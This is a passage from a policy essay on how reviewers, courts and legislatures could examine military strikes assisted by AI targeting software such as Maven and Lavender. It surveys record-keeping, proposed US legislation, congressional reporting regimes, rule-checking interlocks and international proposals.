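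Even with a good log, a reviewer may be unable to run the model as it was when the decision was made. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that after Google left the project in 2019, another company maintained the algorithms Google had built for it. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Someone investigating a 2019 strike might find nobody who could run the algorithms. The problem can arise much sooner after a strike. Palantir has reportedly changed Maven since the Minab strike, so the current version might not behave as it did that day.

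If the military has kept the model, its settings and the data it received, a reviewer can run the program again. She can't do the same with an officer, because he can't forget what he has learned since and decide again. If the program marked a school as military based on an old satellite image, she can replace the image with a newer one and see whether the label changes, or run the program on a thousand other schools and count how many it marks as military. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, but she can repeat the request a hundred times and find out how often the answer is wrong.

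### Who decided, and in how many seconds?

A log will normally identify the officer who approved a target, but it is harder to establish whether that officer exercised any judgment. In the best-known allegations, +972 reported that officers spent 20 seconds checking each name marked by Israel's Lavender program, often only to make sure that the target was a man. One of the magazine's sources, whom Airwars also quotes, said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

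The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists and replied that its analysts must examine each target independently. Much of this reply is about what the rules require, while the magazine's sources described what officers did, so both could be accurate. The army's own records would probably show how long each check took.

A quick approval may not be careless, because other people may have spent days on the file beforehand. A reviewer can learn more from the pattern of approvals. The magazine's sources said that a manual check of several hundred names found about 10% of them to be wrong. At that error rate, the chance that 50 names in a row are all correct is about one in 200. If the log shows an officer approving 50 in a row, the reviewer can conclude that the officer almost certainly approved somebody who should not have been on the list, even without knowing who.

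The same concern has come up in the United States. Kraus relates that one American officer told Manson he agreed with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough when there is so little time to intervene.

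Some important decisions never reach the officer who approves the target. A program that scores people needs a cutoff, and one of +972's sources said that the number of people on Lavender's list depended on where the army set it. Lowering the cutoff could add thousands of names at once. The target folders might not mention that choice, so a reviewer who read only the folders could miss the decision that affected the most people.

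### On what grounds?

AI most damages a reviewer's ability to find out why a judgment was made. An analyst who calls a building a missile store can explain why, perhaps badly, but a vision model produces only a label and a score. If an investigator asks a language model why it ranked a warehouse so high, it will generate a fluent answer that may have little to do with what produced the ranking. The EU's Court of Justice raised a similar concern about using self-learning systems to screen air passengers.

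A reviewer should still separate what the software found from what people inferred. In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the program Maven spotted a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm and later said that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim. On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the judgment about whether it was a threat was human, and an investigator could question the commander about it in the ordinary way.

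There is a strong argument that reviewers do not need to understand the model at all. Courts and tribunals judge a commander by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg considered the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had ordered the destruction of much of northern Norway because he thought Soviet troops were pursuing him. They were not, but the judges acquitted him on that charge because he honestly believed they were, and the facts as he saw them justified that belief. The judges could decide this without reconstructing how each of his scouts had reached a conclusion.

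Judges already deal with detectors whose workings they cannot inspect. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog had signaled drugs in a truck. The US Supreme Court held that a dog's record in training or certification can justify trusting its alert, although the defendant may contest that record. The judges did not need to know what the dog smelled. By analogy, a reviewer of targeting software would look at how it had performed in tests, whether the tests resembled the place where officers used it, and what the commander had been told about the results.

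A system's accuracy figures can help a reviewer judge whether an officer was right to rely on it. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 the US military's Maven algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. An officer who knew this and relied on the system's label alone in a snowstorm would have trouble defending the decision. If nobody had told the officer, the reviewer would want to know who had withheld the figures.

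The argument is convincing for judging a commander. But if the software had passed its tests and everybody used it as instructed, each person may have acted reasonably even though the strike killed the wrong people. The widow would then learn that nobody was to blame, much as the family of Luul and Mariam did. Finding out why the program was wrong, and whether it will be wrong again, does require some work on the model, or at least many more tests of it.

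Contractors may resist that work. The Brennan Center says that the military itself has difficulty inspecting proprietary targeting algorithms for hidden biases. In 2025 the Army called a battlefield communications system designed by Palantir and Anduril a "black box" because nobody could tell whether unauthorized users were accessing its data. The Army has apparently since reduced that problem. Deeks hopes that technology companies might act as a check on the government, but Patel points out that Deeks's own book describes how they could misstate a system's reliability or refuse to share its data.

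Trade secrets are a weaker obstacle than state secrets. American judges regularly order companies to produce confidential designs and restrict who may read them, and the Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena a contractor's documents. A company can also have its own reasons to disclose information. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic told the court under oath that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government has disclosed less than that about the software used in any strike.

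### What precautions did they take?

Attackers have to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and software can make more checks feasible. Thirty years ago, a staff could not have compared every old target photograph with a recent one before a war. Now a program could do much of that overnight. A commander who had such a program and did not use it has a worse excuse than one who had none. Since the program would normally record whether anybody ran the comparison, AI probably makes this part of a reviewer's work easier.

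Checks can exist only on paper. A log may record that an analyst opened an image without showing whether the analyst examined it properly. Marijan therefore wants armed forces to document decisions throughout a system's life in a form an outside body can follow, and thinks records kept for internal use will not be enough.

### What outsiders found in Somalia

No official reviewer has published an estimate of whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians. Shabibi, of Airwars, tried to make one from outside in November 2026. He compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the main figures. The table adds deaths per strike.

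| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

These figures come mostly from local reports, which Airwars grades by the number and quality of the sources. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces killed between 91 and 167 civilians in Somalia over the whole campaign, while the United States has confirmed five.

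Deaths tripled mainly because strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher rate may itself be due to chance. If the risk that a strike would harm civilians had stayed the same, a gap as wide as the one between one in seven and one in five would still appear about a quarter of the time.

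The increase in strikes has another obvious cause. In spring 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, officers needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration also let people lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the rest of 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to a 2019 report on SpaceWar, a military news site. That is just under four a month in both periods, so on this count the jump came before Maven, and the pace hardly changed in Maven's first year. It rose sharply in early 2019, to 24 strikes in two months.

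It is unclear how much anyone used the software at first. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia thought it useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, although more than half of its detections were wrong.

The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused any deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it does. He says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and his figures support this. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same country and the same months. Shabibi (2026) notes in the version of *Maven's dawn* on Airwars' site that the number of strikes Maven assisted is still classified. An inspector with access could ask for a list of those strikes, though the answers about al-Rawi raise doubts about whether the Pentagon could produce one.

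### The duty to exercise discretion

So far a person has approved every strike. *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) implies that a reviewer should condemn some attacks simply because no person approved them. Its argument starts from public law, the law on how a state may use its power over individuals. Most wars today set a strong state against an armed group in a weak one. The attacking state decides the fate of people who have no effective government to protect them, so it resembles a governing authority more than an equal opponent, and it owes those people some of an authority's duties.

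One such duty requires officials with legal discretion to use it in each case rather than settle every case in advance by a fixed rule. Lieblich and Benvenisti find a similar idea in the laws of war, which require "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. They read this as a duty to keep reconsidering until the last moment before firing. An autonomous weapon follows a program written earlier and cannot question its own reasoning, so the state has made its decision in advance. Deciding in advance fails to consider the particular person whom the weapon is about to kill. It is also bad policy, since nobody can foresee everything that happens in a war.

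In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to government experts at the UN, Lieblich (2016) answers several objections. He argues that the programmers used discretion, but too early. The commander who launches the weapon cannot predict what it will do, and a weapon he could predict would be too simple to obey the law. A weapon that somebody can still adjust up to the last minute is probably not autonomous. Landmines involve the same delay between decision and harm, but he thinks this only shows what is wrong with landmines. He thinks that even enemy soldiers are owed some discretion, because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target.

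The argument has force, but several of its steps are open to doubt. Many states would reject the idea that they govern the people they are fighting, and the idea fits a war between two navies badly. The reply about the commander also needs more argument. A captain cannot predict exactly what a lieutenant will do but knows from experience what the lieutenant usually does, and a commander could know a weapon in the same statistical way.

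The line between autonomous and ordinary weapons is less clear than Lieblich suggests. He says that the time between firing a bullet or rocket and impact is too short to matter. But a Tomahawk cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, and the older models could not change course for a new target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that a broad definition of autonomous weapons includes missiles that home in on radar signals and many loitering munitions, which armed forces have used for years.

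Lieblich relies on a British case, *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology* (1971), that can support either side. A ministry refused grants for any item that cost less than £25, and the judges allowed this as long as officials would listen to an applicant with something new to say. So public law allows fixed rules if somebody remains open to exceptions. People under attack can't write to the pilot, so the closest equivalent in war is something like the pilot seeing a child run into the street.

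Critics also reply that soldiers have little discretion themselves. Orders are meant to spare them from weighing everything again, and they must refuse only manifestly unlawful ones. This is a fair point about soldiers, but it does less to weaken the conclusion, because somebody higher up has normally considered the target, whereas an autonomous weapon may strike a target that nobody considered.

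Technology may turn out to be the weakest point of Lieblich's argument. He limits his conclusion to machines that cannot exercise "true" discretion. AI models can now revise a plan when new information arrives, whereas in 2016 it was natural to picture a weapon's software as a list of rules. It is hard to say whether this counts as discretion in his sense, and he offers no test for it.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) grants that machines may be better than people at following the law, but notes that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets without obliging them to, so a soldier can let an enemy go. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds turns that permission into something like a command. An article from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI describes this as making the legal ceiling into the operational floor. Programmers could build in some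 restraint, such as telling the weapon to ignore retreating soldiers, but that would be a general policy, and mercy usually depends on the particular case. The argument is of limited use to a reviewer, because investigators ask why somebody died and almost never why a soldier held fire.

The duty Lieblich and Benvenisti propose is more practical to review, even for someone who rejects their theory of war. The reviewer would ask whether, at the moment of the attack, a person who knew the current situation could still have stopped it. To answer that, the reviewer needs timings and communication records but doesn't need to inspect the model's internals.

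### When the decision moves back to the order to deploy

When AI only supports a decision, the reviewer can question the official who made it. With an autonomous weapon, the reviewer has to examine the order to release it, which a commander may have given hours before it struck. The reviewer needs to find out what the commander knew about who lived in the area, how the weapon had performed in similar places, and whether anyone could have recalled it when conditions changed. Armies have had to keep similar records before, since a 1996 treaty protocol requires those who lay mines to record where they put them.

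The Pentagon's directive fits this approach. According to the Brennan Center, broader human input into where and how to use a weapon may satisfy the directive's requirement of "appropriate" human judgment. But Patel complains that the directive does not define "appropriate" or address who would be responsible for unlawful damage. A reviewer could still apply the ordinary law of war. The military law scholar Schmitt, replying to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, argued that weapons that cannot meet the legal standards are already unlawful.

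The distinction has its own risks. In November 2026 countries were deciding at the UN whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that the treaty would not cover Maven, because under the definition in use one system must both select the target and strike it. A military could stay outside the treaty by keeping a person to click "accept", even though that person might exercise less judgment than a careful commander who sets the limits for an autonomous weapon.

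Wood and colleagues discuss intermediate weapons, which finish an attack alone if the link to the operator fails. These may be easier to review. If the operator had already chosen a particular truck, a reviewer can treat that choice as the decision, provided the drone's own record shows that it hit the same truck.

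## What legal changes would let AI-assisted uses of force be reviewed?

A reviewer who has the target folder and the software's logs can learn a good deal about a strike, but no American law lets the widow of a bystander killed in it put those records before a judge. Congress could change most of this. It passed the statutes that leave her without a claim, and it can override many judge-made rules. It probably cannot lower the constitutional minimum for standing, and it may not be able to take away the president's control over secrets.

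### A right to sue over a wrongful strike

The Federal Tort Claims Act already lets people sue the United States when its employees carelessly injure somebody. To extend it to strikes, Congress would have to remove, for strikes, its exceptions for claims that arise in a foreign country, for combatant activities in wartime and for discretionary functions. Congress would also have to define when a strike is wrongful, because the act relies on local accident law, which wasn't written for missile strikes. Vladeck's proposal, from the debate over a drone court, would similarly allow suits over strikes, but only for token damages.

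The definition would largely decide whether the claim survives the political question doctrine. If the widow has to prove that the strike was excessive, a judge who follows El-Shifa may still treat her claim as a challenge to the wisdom of the attack. Congress could instead legally require particular steps, such as checking every building against a recent image. A judge would not have to weigh a missile store against a neighbor's life to determine whether officers had done that. The widow would still have to show that the check would have saved her husband, unless the statute required judges to presume it.

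A statute would do much less for an American who thinks he is on a target list. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Congress had given all of them a right to sue, but the Supreme Court allowed damages claims only from the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses, because an alert that stayed in a file had harmed nobody. A person on a target list could still ask a court for an order to prevent the harm if the danger was imminent and substantial, but he would again have to prove he was on the list, which is secret.

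The new law would also have to explicitly address the state secrets privilege. The State Secrets Protection Act, a 2008 Senate bill that Congress never passed, would have required judges to examine the disputed evidence themselves and order an unclassified substitute where possible. If the government refused to supply one in a suit against it, the judge would have decided that point in the other side's favor. The Bush administration objected that the bill took control of secrets away from the president.

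Administrations of both parties have fought lawsuits over strikes, and they would fight this bill too. They would argue that an enemy's relatives could use the courts to learn how American forces find targets. They could also draw a constitutional argument from Kavanaugh's opinion in the El-Shifa case, at least for short campaigns in self-defense.

The objection that courts would face too many suits is weaker. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in the first 40 days of the Iran war. If American strikes had caused all of those deaths and each had led to a suit, federal courts would have received about 1,700 cases beyond the roughly 300,000 civil cases they get each year.

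A negligence claim would still fail if nobody was careless, as can happen with software that passed its tests. In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof addressed a similar problem with autonomous weapons by proposing "war torts", under which the state would be liable for serious unlawful harm even if no individual was to blame. That would get the widow compensation, though she might learn less about what went wrong.

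### Records of what the software showed

A right to sue is worth little if nobody can reconstruct the strike. The law would have to make the military keep at least these things:

- what the program displayed, including the score, any alerts and the dates of the images behind them
- what people did with it, including which images they opened, for how long, and which nominations they rejected
- the settings, such as the cutoff for getting onto a list, and who chose them
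- the model itself, in the version used, with enough of the surrounding software to run it again

Several Senate bills from 2026 would make some of the legal changes needed to review AI-assisted uses of force. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of them. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses, and Senator Adam Schiff's would create repositories of incidents and failures. The comparison finds little in any of the six about which information an investigator would need to reconstruct a decision, so the Pentagon would probably decide that itself.

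Keeping the records would cost little. If the file on each of the 13,000 targets struck in 38 days took up a gigabyte, they would all fit on a single large hard drive. Preserving the model is harder when a company owns it, but the Pentagon could require it by contract. President Trump's June memorandum on military AI already calls for contract clauses to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially modifying systems the military relies on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). Requiring suppliers to keep old versions would be a modest addition to those clauses.

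The Pentagon can trace some of AI's role in strikes when it wants to. In June 2026 its chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn court filing that a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Central Command had told journalists that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI was involved in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The two statements concern different years and systems, and a total is easier to produce than the history of one target, but someone had evidently counted the targets where AI played a part.

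A duty to keep records also needs a penalty for losing them. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may presume that lost electronic files were unfavorable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. An office that let its logs expire through neglect would escape that presumption. Congress could follow the Dutch court in the Chora case and have the government lose when it cannot explain its choice of target.

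The duty should cover all planned strikes, because a unit could otherwise avoid it by nominating its targets by hand. Officers will dislike a permanent record of how many seconds they spent on each name, and security staff will point out that the archive would be valuable to foreign spies. The security concern is reasonable, but it also applies to target folders, which the military already keeps.

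Logging would help an inspector straight away, because inspectors do not need a claimant. It would do nothing about standing, immunity or secrecy.

### The defense authorization bill for 2027

Congress passes a defense authorization act almost every year, so members use it to pass rules that would probably fail on their own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 act on June 10, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text.

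The Senate draft would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A person would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and stop it, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would write into law the senior review of autonomous weapons that Directive 3000.09 now requires. It would also require realistic testing and a repository of failures and near misses. Officials would have to sort AI systems used in targeting into two tiers by the level of human judgment needed to limit the risk to people, including civilians.

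The House bill is looser but would do more about software like Maven, which currently needs no senior review. It would have the Pentagon extend the directive to AI that supports planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change". The Pentagon would write the revised policy, but would have to address auditability and traceability in it.

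The requirements most useful to a court are those a judge can check, such as whether a test or a review took place. The current directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which both the Pentagon and the senators like, has no clear definition, and a judge would probably leave its meaning to the Pentagon. Putting the directive's procedure into a statute would still matter, because a secretary can rewrite a directive at any time, and Judge Brown held in the bin Ali Jaber case that publishing rules for drone strikes did not authorize judges to enforce them.

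Neither bill creates a right to sue or requires the records to be sent routinely to anyone outside the Pentagon. According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills addresses the pace of operations or reviews after AI-assisted strikes. Most would require technical failures to be counted, but few would require harm to civilians to be reported. The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check the systems, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

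A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgment. The secretary could waive the ban only if, among other conditions, the weapon's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. That condition deserves more attention than it has had, because a reviewer could check it with numbers. Early Maven would have failed a test like this, since it identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The Senate committee kept Slotkin's prohibitions and dropped the waiver, which makes the ban stricter but removes the error-rate test.

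Resistance to the AI provisions themselves has been fairly mild. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, thinks AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he worries that Congress will be slow to loosen its rules as the software improves, which is a fair concern about any fixed limit on errors or uses. Defense Secretary Hegseth is a more serious opponent. Shoker and Dorsey quote him describing safety and legal practices as "operational risks", and he has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers.

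The bill has struggled because of the war in Iran. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, and most Democrats voted no because they objected to the war, according to Lee (2026), *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. On July 14 the Senate had voted 50–46 on whether to take up its own bill, short of the 60 votes needed, and it had not tried again by mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise.

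On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a package that might include both government funding and the defense act, and told reporters that the text might come out that weekend (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Both bills expire if Congress doesn't pass them by January 3, 2027. Reed is then in line to chair the Senate committee, so the AI provisions would probably return, though President Trump would still have to sign them.

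The June memorandum gave the executive until September 3 to revise Directive 3000.09 on its own. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) found no public evidence that it had done so.

### Reporting to Congress on the model of covert action

Ashley Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk national security AI similar to those it requires on covert action, which is secret activity abroad in which the government hides its role. Under a 1991 law, the president must approve each covert action in a signed finding that it is necessary and important to national security, and must report it to the intelligence committees of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can initially tell only eight senior members.

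Patel objects that a targeting system produces no separate events to report. The law could instead require a report on the decision to use the system in a certain way. An official would sign a finding that allows the use, such as letting Maven nominate buildings in cities as targets, and send it to the committees with the test results behind the decision. A new finding would be due when the software or its use changed substantially. This resembles programmatic review, except that Congress could object but would have no vote.

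Congress already requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes this category as built around killing or capturing specific individuals. The Pentagon must also brief the committees on offensive cyber operations every three months and give them written notice within 48 hours of those that the law classes as sensitive. A strike on a building that Maven recommended as a target does not fit easily under any of these requirements.

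Reports of this kind avoid the obstacles of standing, immunity and the political question doctrine because no court is involved, and they get secret material to people outside the executive. Their weakness is that legislators may not follow up on them. Malik and colleagues cite a classic argument by the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz that legislators prefer to wait for complaints because searching for problems takes a lot of time and effort. Waiting works for farm subsidies, since unhappy farmers complain to their representatives, but people who live near a target in Iran have no representative in the legislature that receives the reports.

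Presidents have also resisted reporting to Congress on time. In January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding on secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress, which learned of the sales from the press about ten months later. Congress passed the 1991 law in response to the scandal, but it still lets a president delay a report if he later explains why.

### Telling legislatures within 72 hours

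In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed a reporting rule for offensive cyber operations that use autonomous systems and could affect civilian infrastructure. A government would have 72 hours after authorizing such a system to notify a legislative committee cleared to see classified information. The notice would confirm that officials had established who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed proportionality, and it would describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. It would not include the underlying intelligence. Defensive tools would be exempt.

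The committee could then question, in closed session, the staff who had done the internal review, and publish a redacted finding. An agency can easily write an empty summary, but it is harder for several people to keep up a false story through rounds of questions. This seems plausible, though Malik and colleagues concede they know of no direct test of it in secret oversight.

Their most useful finding is that hardly any legislature could lawfully receive such a notice. They compared committees in six democracies, and five of the six have a legal route to classified material. But the laws that let the committees see secrets often bar them from operations that are planned or under way:

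- Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can generally examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over.
- Australia's committee may not review particular operations at all, whether past, present or proposed.
- France withholds current operations and also the government's instructions about them, which would include the authorization itself.
- Germany's committee supervises the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units.
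- India's defense committee has no legal right to secret briefings in the first place.

That leaves the American intelligence committees, which qualify only when the operation runs under the rules for intelligence agencies. Military cyber operations are reported to the defense committees, which the comparison did not score. The researchers interpreted the statutes themselves. As a check, they had a language model code the same laws in three separate runs, and each run identified only the American committees as able to receive the notice.

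Malik and colleagues take Canada as the model for reform. A Canadian minister can stop a committee of parliamentarians from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would do harm, but the minister must give reasons, and the bar ends when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would keep that arrangement and add a duty to give the committee the authorization record at the start, so that nobody could quietly rewrite it after a failure.

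Governments will object that legislators leak secrets. Officials could also quietly avoid giving notice by never making the internal determination that triggers it, so Malik and colleagues want the duty to begin when a commander authorizes the deployment. The rule would need adapting for armed drones because 72 hours, though quick for Parliament, is so long that the notice would normally arrive after a strike had killed people. The proposal would also do little in a country where the governing party controls the committee and does not want to question the government.

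### Legal rules built into the machine

The other proposals have people review decisions that machines helped to make. A group led by the Australian lawyer Natasha Blycha proposes a design called Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which some of the law would operate inside the machine before it acts.

A defense ministry would first register each autonomous system and record the officer accountable for it. Planners would write the mission order in the usual format and attach simple rules to its paragraphs that a computer can apply. Each rule would have a condition, an act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A military lawyer would review the rules, and the officer who approved the order would sign them electronically. During the mission, a component called a legal interlock would check each planned act against the rules and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a commander. For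 the gravest kinds of attack, the interlocks of several officers would all have to allow the act.

One worked example is an imaginary search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. It carries its rules on a dedicated chip because it is expected to lose contact. While out of contact, it rejects any maneuver outside the rules, and its authority to continue ends at preset limits. When the link returns, it sends back a record of every decision.

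The design would appeal to a reviewer because it keeps a record and its rules are written as text. An outside body could read the rules before the mission and criticize them, which it cannot do with the inside of a neural network. The design also works at high speed, at least for rules about measurable things such as area, time and type of target.

It handles errors in the machine's information much less well. A rule against striking schools would not have saved the school in Minab, because the database listed the building as part of a naval base, but a rule against striking any building without a recent image might have. The result therefore depends on which rules people think to write, and proportionality is hard to write as a rule of this kind. Lieblich and Benvenisti would presumably object that writing such rules means exercising judgment in advance, though the power to refer a case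 to a commander partly answers that objection.

Nobody has shown that the system works in war. Blycha and colleagues plan simulations, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. In their design the armed forces would write the rules, so the system would not make review more independent unless an outsider approves the rules or holds a copy of the record.

Commanders will also dislike weapons that can block firing, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who may set limits. A lock controlled by the military would avoid the complaint about suppliers setting limits, but it could still stop a soldier from firing in an emergency. An override that leaves a record may be the best compromise, because an investigator would know exactly when someone had set the rule aside and could ask why.

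### International proposals

Governments and other groups met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI under UN General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those meetings, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had guaranteed, among other things, meaningful human control and systems whose outputs people can explain and trace. The briefing also calls for common good practices for auditing and post-attack review, and for accessible ways for victims to obtain redress.

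These recommendations leave open who would do the auditing and reviewing, so an army could use its own staff and still claim to follow them. The states that matter most are unlikely to adopt the moratorium. The briefing observes that many governments treat military AI as a strategic necessity, and Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes an American policy of expanding its use.

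One legal argument in the briefing could help a reviewer even without a moratorium. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that a military cannot choose a faster method of attack and then use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for taking fewer precautions. This argument is persuasive for the first day of a war that the attacker had planned for months, but less so when the enemy sets the pace.

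Shoker and Dorsey call for independent oversight by people who can audit both the software's performance and how officers use it. They also want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, rather than wait for evidence of harm. If the United States created an auditor with power to block software, the president could probably dismiss its head under *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress could instead place the auditor under itself, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, but the auditor could then only report on software, not block it.

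The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, is the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Its November 2026 review conference had on its agenda whether to negotiate a new agreement. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2019 they agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that such weapons must operate within a responsible chain of command. Those principles do not provide for an outside reviewer, the convention has no inspectorate, and its talks on autonomous weapons do not cover Maven.

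### The proposals set against the obstacles

"Bypassed" means the proposal avoids the obstacle by using a committee. The speed column shows whether the proposal would let anyone check an attack before it happens.

| Proposal | Claimant | Immunity | Political question | Secrecy | Technical record | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Solved for relatives, mostly not for people on lists | Solved | Eased if the duties are precise | Only if the act limits the privilege | No | No |
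| Duty to keep logs and models | No | No | No | No | Solved | No |
| 2027 defense bills | No | No | Eased by firm duties, if somebody can sue | No | Partly | Tests systems, not strikes |
| Covert-action model | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Solved for committees only | Partly | Covers systems, not strikes |
| 72-hour notice | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Partly, for committees only | Partly | Usually too late for a strike |
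| Rules inside the machine | No | No | No | No | Largely solved | Solved for measurable rules |
| Human Rights Watch | Asks for redress | Not addressed | Not addressed | Asks for transparency | Asks for traceability | Moratorium until use is slow enough for human judgment |
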